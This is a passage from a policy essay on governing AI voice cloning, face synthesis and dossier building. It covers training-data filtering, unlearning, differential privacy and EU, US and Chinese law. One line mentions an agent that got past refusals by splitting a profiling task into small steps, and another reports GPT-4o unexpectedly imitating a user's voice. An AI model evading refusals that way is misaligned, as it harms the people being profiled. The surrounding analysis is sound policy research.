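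O'Brien and colleagues found an important limit to filtering. When they gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer along with each question, the models did well, because they could still use facts from the passage that they had not learned in training. Rathi and Radford did not report an equivalent test for medicine.

### Why voices and faces are harder to filter

Someone cloning Carol's voice or searching for mossyboots always gives the model material about the target, just as the person in the earlier example supplies the passage. Filtering would therefore have to remove the model's skill at using that material, and it is hard to tell which training examples teach that skill. A paragraph about viruses is easy to recognise, but any recording of a person talking can help a speech model learn how voices differ, and any text that describes people could help a language model compare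 two accounts. A developer could leave out guides to unmasking people online, but a model that can match job applicants to vacancies would still have most of the skill needed to do it.

Training on far fewer voices weakens cloning, as Jia and colleagues' experiment suggested. *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (2018) describes a system trained on just 84 speakers and used to clone 16 others. When researchers fitted only an identity embedding to each new person, listeners' similarity ratings stayed at about 2.4 with either one recording or 100. When they fine-tuned the whole model, the ratings rose from 2.55 with one recording to 3.14 with 100. The small training set therefore offered some protection to people with a single short clip online and less to those with many.

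Training sets have grown towards millions of hours of speech, but later systems have also worked with far less. *U-Style* (2023) reports good similarity to the target voice after training on 100 hours of speech. With 500 hours, its clones came close to those of VALL-E, which had trained on 60,000. A limit on speech data would have to be very strict to prevent cloning.

Experiments with image models support the same conclusion. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 9 million photographs after filtering out paintings, drawings and other art. About 0.7% of a checked sample still contained some art. They then fine-tuned the model separately for each of 17 artists, using 9 to 50 of the artist's paintings. In 76% of comparisons, people preferred the new model's imitation of the style to one from Stable Diffusion prompted with the artist's name. The researchers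 conclude that restricting training data may not be enough to protect a style. A painter's style differs from a face, but users add both to a model in much the same way.

In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested removing pictures of children from image datasets, one of the precautions that Thorn's advice allows for. They trained models from scratch with and without the filter, using pictures of children wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for the images they wanted to prevent. The best automatic detector found 94% of the pictures of children, a rate that would miss millions in a dataset of billions. In one test, it also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children.

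The filtered models were worse at producing the test image but could still do it. Fine-tuning removed most of the remaining difficulty. When the researchers fine-tuned models to show one particular child, whether the original training data had included images of children made no significant difference, although only five people rated those pictures. Creţu and colleagues conclude that the filter gives limited protection if the developer keeps the model on its own servers and none if anyone can download it.

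The paper also simulates a perfect filter by using a cartoon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion was trained. The model couldn't draw the character from a description but could after fine-tuning. So even if a model had been trained on no images of Carol, someone could still add Carol's face through fine-tuning.

A much broader filter can keep ordinary prompts from working. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier model whose developers removed people from its training data and then could not get it to draw any. Such a filter would prevent most fake pictures of Carol, but also family scenes, fashion designs and illustrations for a history book. In one of the two datasets, even the narrower filter on children made the model worse at drawing playgrounds.

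### Blurring faces or replacing them

Blurring faces lets a developer keep a photograph without showing the model what the people in it look like. If the software finds Carol's face in the school picture and blurs it, the model can't learn her face from that picture, but it can still learn her clothes, her surroundings and any name in the caption.

Automatic blurring misses many faces in a very large dataset. *DataComp* (2023) describes a public collection of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs whose download tool blurs faces by default. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) estimates that the tool misses a face in 100 to 119 million of these samples. That is under 1% of the collection, and most of the missed faces are small. Anyone downloading the images can also turn the blurring off.

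How much hiding faces reduces a model's performance depends on what the model is for. *DataComp* found a negligible effect on models that classify pictures, since a dog is still recognisable when its owner's face is blurred. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021), models trained on ordinary photographs lost an average of 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points of accuracy when faces in the test pictures were hidden.

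Image generators lose more, because they have to reproduce what they were trained on. *Unlocking Pre-trained Image Backbones for Semantic Image Synthesis* (2023) reports training an existing generator on blurred versions of three datasets. A standard measure of the distance between generated and real images (lower is better) rose by 0.3 points for street scenes and by 1.8 for the most affected dataset. A generator trained only on blurred faces would presumably produce blurred faces, which would protect Carol until somebody fine-tuned it on clear ones.

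A developer could instead train on artificial faces. This approach is most developed in face recognition, which can help someone compiling a dossier decide whether two photographs show the same person. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on about half a million images, using five tests where guessing would score 50%.

| Training pictures | Average accuracy |
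|---|---|
| Real photographs (CASIA-WebFace) | 94.7% |
| Best artificial set of similar size (VariFace) | 94.1% |
| Artificial faces built from scans of 511 consenting people (DigiFace-1M) | 83.5% |

A larger version of VariFace reached 95.7%, though it had the advantage of more pictures. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) found that two collections of artificial faces could also replace real photographs for comparing the accuracy of different models.

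Training on synthetic faces benefits the people whose photographs developers would otherwise have used, but it does not protect the people whom the finished model can recognise. Many of the generators also learned from real faces. The one behind a set called Arc2Face trained on WebFace42M, a collection of 42 million photographs of 2 million people. The set built from consenting people's scans avoids most of this problem, but with a clear loss of accuracy. A law that banned real faces from recognition datasets could therefore keep them out and still leave the capability almost unchanged.

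### Removing a person from a finished model

Retraining a large model for each request would be extremely expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to edit existing ones. In image models, concept removal changes the parameters so that a name or phrase no longer produces the matching picture. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes removing 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds on a single graphics processor, with little damage to other concepts.

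This suits a celebrity whose face the model has learned to associate with a name, but it does little for Carol, because the user would supply her face by uploading a photograph.

Removal is also less thorough than simple tests suggest. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) tested methods for removing everyday subjects such as dogs and ships. With ordinary text prompts, the original model drew the requested subject 96% of the time, and three edited versions did so between 15% and 26% of the time. With other kinds of input, the removed subjects appeared much more often, in many cases more than half the time. These results may not apply exactly to faces, but they are a reason to distrust tests that use only the person's name as a prompt.

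An edit that erases a concept from a model can also miss close variants of it or damage similar concepts. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that a test of whether a model has lost "vehicle" should also ask for cars, and for combinations that include one. An equivalent test for a person would include nicknames, film roles and group photographs.

Machine unlearning is the broader term for making a finished model behave as if it had never learned something. Kim and colleagues went further by training their model to speak in a random voice when given a clip of any of the ten speakers. This reduced similarity to 0.169, and listeners' ratings of how alike the voices sounded fell from 4.44 to 1.28 on a five-point scale. The method also worked for a speaker who had never been in the training data, which retraining without someone's recordings can't do.

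To benefit from this, Carol would have to give the developer recordings of her voice. The model might also refuse to copy people who sound like her, a problem Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

The method did less well on another cloning model. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) applied it to ten speakers, and the similarity between their real and cloned voices fell only from 0.657 to 0.510. Similarity for everyone else also fell, from 0.678 to 0.549, and the training took 430 hours on two graphics processors. The paper's own method, TruS, needs no training. A service using TruS keeps a reference recording of each person who has opted out and adjusts the model's internal calculations when a user tries to clone that person's voice.

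For ten people who were not in the training data, TruS cut similarity from 0.668 to 0.488 and raised the rate of wrong words from 2.0% to 3.3%. The clones might still convince some listeners. TruS leaves the training data unchanged and works only while the model is running. In practice it controls what a service will do, but a user with a downloaded copy could leave it out.

Unlearning facts from language models has similar weaknesses. According to *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026), existing tests often miss facts that come back when someone rephrases the question, as well as damage to unrelated knowledge. For example, a model made to forget that Carol Whitby keeps a whippet called Biscuit might refuse to say who keeps Biscuit but still answer a question about Whitby's dog.

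Later training can reverse unlearning even when nobody intends it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes models that recovered supposedly forgotten material after fine-tuning on loosely related text. It cites an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on subjects such as chemistry restored knowledge of business. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers can often recover what a model has supposedly forgotten. Unlearning may still be useful for a chatbot that runs only on the developer's servers, where the developer controls any further training, but it would not stop that chatbot from finding Carol's podcast page with a search tool.

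### What differential privacy protects

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a result. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced it in 2006. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in Carol's data. A procedure M that involves some randomness is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S:

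Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

Here e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) measures the privacy loss. If ε is 0, each result has the same probability with either dataset, so nobody can learn anything about Carol's data from the result. A larger ε allows the two probabilities to differ more.

Suppose a union asks teachers whether they have ever complained online about their headteacher. Each teacher secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the teacher answers truthfully. If it lands tails, the teacher tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A teacher who has complained will say "yes" 75% of the time, and one who hasn't will say it 25% of the time, so if Carol says "yes", she can plausibly say the coin produced that answer. The ratio of the two probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

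The union can still learn about teachers in general. If 40% of a large group say "yes", the true share is about 30%, because 25% plus half of 30% is 40%.

Privacy losses add up when the procedure is repeated on the same data. If Carol answers the question ten times with new coin tosses, the total ε is about 11. The ratio can then reach 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, so ten answers of "yes" would leave almost no doubt about the truth.

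A developer can apply the same idea to training by limiting how far any one example can move the model's parameters and adding random noise to each adjustment. Each adjustment adds some privacy loss, and training involves many thousands of them. More careful accounting gives a smaller total loss than simple addition, but the developer still has to choose between more noise and a weaker guarantee. Noise tends to make the model less accurate, particularly on rare material, which is also the most likely to identify someone.

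The guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's data. If it covers single documents, the privacy losses add up across Carol's posts. With an ε of 0.1 per document, 30 posts could bring her total to 3, which allows a ratio of about 20. To protect her as a person, the developer would have to group her posts with the podcast page, which requires already knowing that she is mossyboots.

Dwork uses smoking to explain what the guarantee doesn't cover. Suppose a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer raises the premium of a man it knows to be a smoker. The finding has cost him money, but the study would have reached it whether or not he took part. Differential privacy limits the harm from his participation, but it is designed to let people learn about smokers in general from the study.

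A speech model could have a strong differential privacy guarantee for every speaker in its training data and still learn how voices differ. Someone could then use it to clone Carol's voice from her clip, just as the insurer applied the smoking study's finding to the smoker. The same is true of drawing her from a photograph or guessing her age from her posts. Differential privacy is a good defence against memorisation, and it should make it harder for a model to connect facts about one person during training, but it can't prevent the model from applying a general skill to someone who was never in the data.

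### Models that people have already downloaded

A developer starting a new model can still decide what it will learn. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can also replace an older version, control fine-tuning and check what users upload. Data filtering is then one of several protections, and a filtered model can reveal less if the others fail.

Open weights are model parameters that anyone can download. O'Brien and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report's warning that nobody can withdraw every copy once a model is public. Their results make the best case for filtering training data before such a release, because their models resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. But that is only about 0.05% of the text used in the original training. Restoring the knowledge took much more effort than with other safeguards, but someone with a larger budget might still succeed.

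Cloning a voice doesn't require that effort as long as an unfiltered alternative exists. If a new rule removed most speakers from future training sets, someone who wanted to clone Carol's voice could still use ZONOS3-Mini or Qwen3-TTS. The rule might prevent later open models from becoming more convincing, but Carol's podcast clip would still be as easy to misuse as it is now.

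## How do current rules treat the training data and the capability?

Privacy laws mostly regulate how organisations collect and handle information about people, so they mainly affect training data. Newer laws on fake voices and images apply later, when a company offers a tool, someone misuses it or a website hosts the result. The EU regulates all of these stages but has had trouble enforcing its data rules against AI developers. The United States mostly allows training on public data and concentrates on harmful uses.

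### Public data in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects any information about an identifiable person, even if that person has published it. It covers Carol's podcast recording and probably mossyboots's posts, since the details in them could identify their author. A developer needs a legal basis to scrape either one.

Developers usually rely on "legitimate interest". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, sets out the test in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The developer must have a legitimate interest and must need the personal data to pursue it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. The test gives Carol no veto, but her expectations matter. She might expect search engines to find the podcast without expecting a speech model to train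 on it.

The guidelines are a draft, and comments closed on 30 October (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*). They suggest that developers consider synthetic data, filter out certain kinds of information and avoid sites that clearly object to scraping. These steps would help Carol if the dog forum had posted such an objection. But they sort pages by type and source, so they would probably miss a pair like her podcast page and forum posts.

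### When is the model itself personal data?

The GDPR can also apply to a finished model. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of anyone extracting that data, whether through a deliberate attack or an ordinary query. Regulators must judge this case by case.

Suppose one developer fine-tunes a speech model on Carol's twelve minutes so that it speaks like her, and another trains a general cloning model on recordings of thousands of strangers without ever coming across the podcast. The opinion gives almost exactly the first case as an example of a model that can't be anonymous, so the GDPR would cover the model as well as the recording. The EDPB's test concerns only the people in the training data, so the general model might count as anonymous if nobody could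 extract the strangers' data from it, even though it could clone Carol.

The GDPR would apply again when an online service processed Carol's clip to make the clone. The service would need a legal basis for that processing, however it had trained its model. The GDPR would be harder to apply to someone running a downloaded model at home, partly because it exempts purely personal or household activities.

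The opinion also covers models trained unlawfully. If personal data remains in the model, regulators decide case by case how far the original violation affects later use. Another company should check how the model was developed before using it. If the model is truly anonymous, the violation should not affect its later operation. In principle, a developer could therefore collect strangers' voices unlawfully and still lawfully offer a cloning model trained on them.

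### The fine that didn't survive

Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, partly because it found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. A court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 and published its reasons in May. According to PPC Land, the court examined only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, which was that Italy no longer had jurisdiction.

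Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European establishment usually leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no European establishment when ChatGPT launched, so any national regulator could act. Ireland's Data Protection Commission became its lead regulator in February 2024, nine months before the Italian decision. The court held that Italy should have handed the case to Ireland, but did not decide whether the training was lawful.

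The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) argues that this procedural defeat is in practice a defeat on the merits. That is true of the fine, but the Irish regulator could still take up the legal question. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts the fine as Europe's only one over generative AI, although Italy also fined the company behind the chatbot Replika €5 million in 2025.

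GDPR enforcement is generally slow. PPC Land cites EDPB figures showing that only 1.3% of cases led to a fine between 2018 and 2023. It also cites a claim by the campaign group noyb that Ireland had collected 0.6% of the fines it imposed on large companies. Companies had appealed billions of euros of these fines, so Ireland may still collect some of the money.

Regulators can also change what companies do without fining them. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) reported that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages their AI agents could read. The Irish regulator had told them this would break the GDPR. It pointed out that an agent with access to one person's inbox can also read messages from people who don't know it is there. If the companies keep their word, a friend's AI assistant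 won't pass Carol's emails into a training set, but the commitment doesn't cover what she has posted publicly.

### A narrower definition of personal data

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed making it easier to train AI on personal data. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, companies could rely on legitimate interest to train AI systems, subject to conditions. Pseudonymised data would also no longer count as personal data for a company that lacked the means to identify the person.

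Under that definition, mossyboots's posts might not count as personal data for a developer with no way to find out who wrote them. But Lermen and colleagues' agent identified many forum users for a few dollars each. A regulator would have to decide whether a company has "the means" to identify Carol if it could rent such an agent but has never tried. The answer could change with each new model, even if the posts and the company's intentions stayed the same.

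The proposal is not yet law. *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), from the digital rights group EDRi, reported in March that a first compromise among EU governments had dropped several of the GDPR changes, while the AI provisions remained unresolved. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026) described the GDPR amendments in mid-2026 as moving more slowly than a separate package of changes to the EU's AI Act, which lawmakers adopted in July.

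### Public data in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and most states with their own general privacy law exempt publicly available information. In California, this includes information that a business reasonably believes someone lawfully made available to the general public. Carol's podcast and forum posts would probably qualify. California's exemption does not cover biometric information that a business collects without the person's knowledge, which could matter if a company stored an identity embedding of her voice to recognise her.

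California clarified in 2024 that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it. This resembles the EDPB's approach, but California still exempts public information.

These exemptions help developers argue that they may train on what they find online. In *AI and Doctrinal Collapse* (2026), the law professor Alicia Solow-Niederman describes OpenAI as treating its training data as "public enough to scrape" when it argues that the data is free of copyright and privacy restrictions, but "private enough to keep secret" when it refuses to disclose the data because it is proprietary and confidential.

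The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because every page in a dataset can be public while the developer's choice of pages is a trade secret. But claiming protection for a collection whose individual items have none is a form of the mosaic argument. Carol could make the same argument about her scattered posts, and American privacy law would mostly reject it. Solow-Niederman's more practical complaint is that switching between copyright and privacy arguments lets established companies avoid both sets of limits. Secrecy also makes it hard for Carol to find out whether a developer used her recording.

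### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs from websites and social media and built a face-search service that it sells mainly to police. A user uploads a photograph of an unknown person, and the service returns matching pictures with links to their sources. If Clearview had scraped Carol's school website, a user could find her name from a snapshot of her in the street.

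European regulators have repeatedly found this unlawful. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied with the French order, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview argued that European privacy law did not apply to it because it had no offices or customers there. The second French fine suggests that a large fine may not change a foreign company's behaviour if the regulator can't collect it.

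A 2008 Illinois law had more effect. It requires companies to get consent before collecting voiceprints or scans of face geometry. To settle a lawsuit under that law, Clearview agreed in 2022 to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses nationwide. It could still sell to police, though not in Illinois for the first five years.

The EU's AI Act goes further. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that build or expand face-recognition databases through untargeted scraping of the internet or security-camera footage. Restricting data collection suits face recognition well because Clearview can identify Carol only if its database contains a picture of her, so deleting all her pictures would stop it. A voice-cloning model, however, can copy her voice even if its training data included no recordings of her. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the ban also doesn't cover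 scraping faces to train models that generate pictures of fictitious people, so it doesn't stop developers from gathering the pictures an image model needs to learn to generate faces in general.

### A mosaic rule with numbers

The US Justice Department's bulk-data rule, in force since April 2025, comes closest to turning the mosaic theory into a regulation. It restricts transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and to companies and people linked to them. The concern is that a foreign government could combine large datasets to find, blackmail or spy on individuals. Data counts as "bulk" when it covers more than a set number of people or devices.

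| Type of data | Bulk when it covers more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other human molecular data, such as protein profiles | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, including facial images and voiceprints | 1,000 people |
| Precise locations | 1,000 devices |
| Health records | 10,000 people |
| Financial records | 10,000 people |
| Listed personal identifiers, such as account names linked to device numbers | 100,000 people |

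Several parts of the rule reflect the idea that data becomes more dangerous in combination. The rule applies even to anonymised or encrypted data. If a dataset contains more than one type of data, the lowest of their thresholds applies. A set of 5,000 people's health records is below the limit of 10,000, but adding their voiceprints would lower the limit to 1,000. The rule also covers data on locations near listed government sites, in any quantity.

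The rule also settles some of Kerr's questions about which pieces of data count together. It adds up transfers between the same two parties over the previous 12 months. An American company that sold a Chinese buyer the locations of 900 phones in March and another 200 in June would cross the threshold. It would not cross it by selling the locations of 900 phones to each of two unrelated buyers, unless it had split the sale to evade the rule. These limits are somewhat arbitrary and open to criticism, but a company can check whether it has passed them.

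The rule would do little for Carol even if she were American. It excludes data that is lawfully available to the public in widely distributed media, such as open websites, and it is aimed at foreign adversaries rather than a stalker in her own city. However, one of its examples treats selling access to a chatbot that can reproduce its bulk training data as a potential transfer of that data. Like the EDPB's opinion and California's clarification, this example deals with memorisation, and the rule has no equivalent for a model's general skills.

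### Europe's ban on undressing tools

On 2 December 2026, the EU began applying a ban aimed at one capability that can target individuals, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without explicit consent. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Commission's original proposal contained no such ban. EU governments and the European Parliament added it in March 2026, a little over two months after the flood of images from Grok.

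A provider breaks the law by offering a system intended for this purpose. It can also break the law by offering a general-purpose system, under conditions that Jarovsky (2026) quotes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The forbidden output must be "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system must lack reasonable and adequate safeguards. Users break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material.

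The ban regulates capability, but it doesn't require a model to be unable to draw nudity. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. Providers can comply by using cleaned training data, refusals, output filters, limits on use and systems for reporting abuse. They can combine several of these measures, and a regulator can test the model's outputs.

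The "nudification" ban excludes realistic pictures that leave intimate parts covered and show no sexual activity. A fake bikini picture of Carol, like many of those Grok made, would probably fall outside the ban, although she might have a claim under the GDPR or national law. A clone of her voice asking her sister for money would probably fall outside it too, because the ban covers audio only when it is sexual.

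Open models raise a harder question because their providers can't monitor requests. Under the recitals, corrective measures should take account of how the provider released the system. It is less clear whether attaching someone else's LoRA file, which can take a few clicks, counts as a significant modification. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

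Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. The limit is €210 million for a platform with €3 billion in turnover and €140,000 for an undressing app with €2 million. The app's owners might treat that fine as a business cost if they expected to be caught only once. The ban had been in force for only three days by 5 December, so there is no useful evidence yet on compliance.

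On the same day, the grace period ended for older generative AI systems, which must now mark their output as artificial in a form that software can detect. A platform or phone company could use the mark to warn people about a cloned voice. But Carol's sister wouldn't hear the mark on the phone, and a scammer could use an open model that doesn't add one.

Minnesota has also tried to ban undressing technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. Masnick (2026), a commentator on technology law, strongly criticises both such apps and Grok but considers the state's ban far too broad and probably unconstitutional. The EU's recitals include exceptions for uses such as medical imaging and virtual clothes fitting, which are meant to avoid a similar problem. American courts tend to give more protection to tools for making speech and images, so a European-style ban might not survive in the US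 either.

### Taking pictures down

The main US federal law applies after someone has made a picture. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, or to threaten to do so. It covers AI-generated images that a reasonable person couldn't tell from real ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

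The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has begun enforcing the removal duty. It sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May, and in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) it asks people to report platforms that miss the deadline. These steps don't show how often platforms comply. The Act also relies on the victim finding the picture, and it doesn't cover voice clones or non-intimate fakes, such as a picture of Carol collecting a trophy at a dog show.

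An audit covering members of the European Parliament suggests how hard such material is to remove. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites in late September for the names of all 720 members. They linked 50 members to sexual deepfakes. Of those, 46 were women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament.

That headline figure includes much more than pictures that were still online. The audit confirmed live manipulated images of eight members, all women. The names and portraits of 22 members, some of whom may also be in other categories, appeared on "gateway" pages next to a link to an undressing tool. These pages are still worrying because they combine a target's photographs with the means to misuse them. For many other members, only old search results remained, some of which may never have led to a picture. Search results for one website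 remained almost four months after authorities had seized it.

Shultz and colleagues argue that the GDPR already makes such pictures and pages unlawful. Enforcement fails because the operators are often anonymous or outside the EU, and because victims have to complain about one web address at a time. The EU's strongest duties for online platforms apply only to the largest ones, and these sites are small. The audit took place before the new ban applied, so it can serve as a rough baseline for measuring the ban's effect.

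### Who owns a voice or a face?

Many American states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. It works best for celebrities, whose names and faces have market value. In 2024, Tennessee extended its law to cover imitations of anyone's voice. It also made companies liable for offering a tool whose primary purpose is to produce people's voices or likenesses without permission.

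That test is easier on developers than the EU's, because a general speech model that easily cloned Carol's voice might still have reading books aloud as its primary purpose. The EU's test depends on what the provider could foresee and what safeguards it added, but it applies only to sexual material. Neither law requires the provider of a general voice-cloning model to prevent ordinary impersonation.

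Courts and regulators are also applying older laws. In 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the federal claims that two voice actors had brought against Lovo, a company they accused of selling clones of their voices. The judge let their claims under New York's civil rights and consumer protection laws continue. After the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that its rules on artificial voices in automated calls cover AI clones. It fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million for disguising the caller's number rather than for using a cloned voice. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

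The NO FAKES bill, reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would create a national right over realistic digital copies of a person's voice or appearance. It would apply to people who make or share unauthorised copies, services designed mainly to produce them, and platforms that fail to remove them after a complaint. It has exceptions for news, documentaries and parody. If the current Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, members will have to reintroduce it.

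In 2025, Denmark's government proposed a similar right for everyone, as an amendment to its copyright law. The draft would let people demand the removal of realistic imitations of their face, voice or other personal characteristics that were shared without their consent, with exceptions for satire and parody. The government planned for it to take effect on 31 March 2026. Unlike a right of publicity, it would not depend on whether Carol's voice had commercial value. But because it concerns sharing, it would give her less protection against a clone that someone played only to her sister.

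China places more of the responsibility on the companies that provide the tools. Since January 2023, services that let users edit faces or voices have had to prompt them to tell the person whose face or voice is being edited and get that person's separate consent. The prompt is a weak protection because users can ignore it, but it makes it harder for them to claim they didn't know the rule. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label synthetic media, both with a label people can see or hear and with one in the file's metadata.

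A Chinese court has also separated ownership of a recording from rights in the voice. A company that owned the copyright in a voice actor's audiobooks had let a software firm use the recordings to make an AI voice. In 2024, the Beijing Internet Court ruled that permission to use the recordings did not include permission to copy the voice, and awarded the actor 250,000 yuan (about $35,000). By the same reasoning, Carol's podcast host could own the episode without the right to license her voice.

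### What AI companies promise

The large developers' policies forbid much of what these laws cover, and sometimes more. OpenAI's October 2025 policy bars using a person's voice or photorealistic image without consent in ways that could mislead people about what is real. Google's December 2024 policy forbids tracking people without their consent and using personal or biometric data without legally required consent. Anthropic's September 2025 policy prohibits misusing or collecting private information, including through facial recognition.

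These policies are clearer about impersonation than about dossiers. It is debatable whether rules on "private" information apply when an agent uses only public posts. If the headteacher asked a chatbot to work out who mossyboots was, every page it read would be public, but the answer would reveal something Carol had kept to herself.

A rule also matters little if the product doesn't enforce it. xAI's policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people before users began using Grok to make undressed images of strangers. Refusals can fail too, as when Chen and colleagues' agent split its profiling into small steps.

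System cards, which are developers' reports on a model's tests and safeguards, sometimes include evidence that a protection works. OpenAI's 2024 card for GPT-4o describes a test conversation in which the model unexpectedly began speaking in a voice like the user's. To prevent this, OpenAI restricted the model to preset voices and added a program that stops the output if the voice changes. In tests, the program caught every meaningful change. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse to identify speakers by voice, which raised its rate of correct refusals from 83% to 98%. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the results apply only to its own service.

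Speech companies differ in how they check consent. Microsoft requires a recorded statement from the speaker for its custom voices, and Google checks consent for cloning with Gemini. In 2025, Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, examined six voice-cloning services. Four of them (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) had no technical barrier to cloning someone without permission and relied on users to confirm they had the right. Descript and Resemble AI asked for more, such as a newly recorded statement. ElevenLabs required voice verification for its more accurate professional clones, but someone using Carol's podcast clip would need only the instant version.

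### The threshold in frontier safety frameworks

The largest developers also publish frontier safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. The 2025 versions from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had no threshold for voice cloning, likeness synthesis or dossier building. They focused on dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control.

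OpenAI's version explains the omission most clearly. It tracks capabilities that could cause "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A voice-cloning scam that robs one family is far below that level. Even the total losses from AI-related fraud reported to the FBI in 2025 were less than $1 billion.

Google DeepMind's framework includes harmful manipulation, which is closer to targeting individuals, but it concerns models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour at scale. A developer could therefore release a model that was much better at identifying pseudonymous forum users without crossing any threshold in these frameworks. The developer might still test for this ability and add safeguards under its ordinary usage policies, as OpenAI did with speaker identification, but the frameworks would not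 require it to delay the release.

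## Should person-targeted capabilities be governed separately?

Separate rules could be laws aimed at tools that copy or profile people, or dedicated thresholds in developers' safety frameworks. The case for such rules is good for voice cloning. For likeness synthesis, it is strongest for sexual images. Dossier building is harder to separate from ordinary reading and searching, so rules on who may profile whom are more likely to work than rules on the model.

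### Small harms that add up

A threshold designed for catastrophes can miss small harms that add up to a large one. If scammers used one voice-cloning tool to take $10,000 from each of 20,000 families, the losses would total $200 million, about a thousandth of the financial damage that OpenAI's framework treats as severe. A separate threshold could count victims instead. Grok, which produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, would probably exceed any such threshold.

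The scale of person-targeted AI is a reason to write safety frameworks for it, even though burglary also harms one home at a time and crowbars have no such frameworks. A burglar can break into only so many houses in a night, whereas Lermen and colleagues' agent could investigate thousands of people for a few dollars each. The police would still need as long as ever to look into each complaint.

### Consent and the moment of targeting

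A service asked to clone Carol's voice could require her agreement first, because the request targets a particular person, whereas someone who asks a chatbot how to grow a dangerous virus may not have a particular victim in mind. Denmark's draft law and the NO FAKES bill both rely on the idea of requiring the targeted person's agreement.

The provider can also naturally check a request when the user uploads the reference sample. A general speech model isn't aimed at Carol until a user uploads her podcast clip. The provider can't do this if the user runs a downloaded model, and an image model may need only a celebrity's name, which leaves no sample to check.

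Consent is a poor test when the public has an interest in the target. A government minister is unlikely to agree to a satirical video, or to a journalist's file on the minister's business dealings. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, opposes the NO FAKES bill partly because it expects platforms to remove lawful parody to avoid lawsuits. In an early article on deepfakes, the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron also rejected a general ban, because altering a picture or recording isn't harmful in itself. Masnick objects to Minnesota's undressing ban on similar grounds.

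These objections are strong against a complete ban on likenesses but weaker against a consent check for voice cloning, especially if the law exempts clearly labelled satire. However, a provider can't be sure that the user will keep the label.

Researchers would need an exception too. Wen and Li could not have asked Anthropic's anonymous interviewees for permission to try to identify them, because asking would have required knowing who they were.

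### Do existing laws already cover this?

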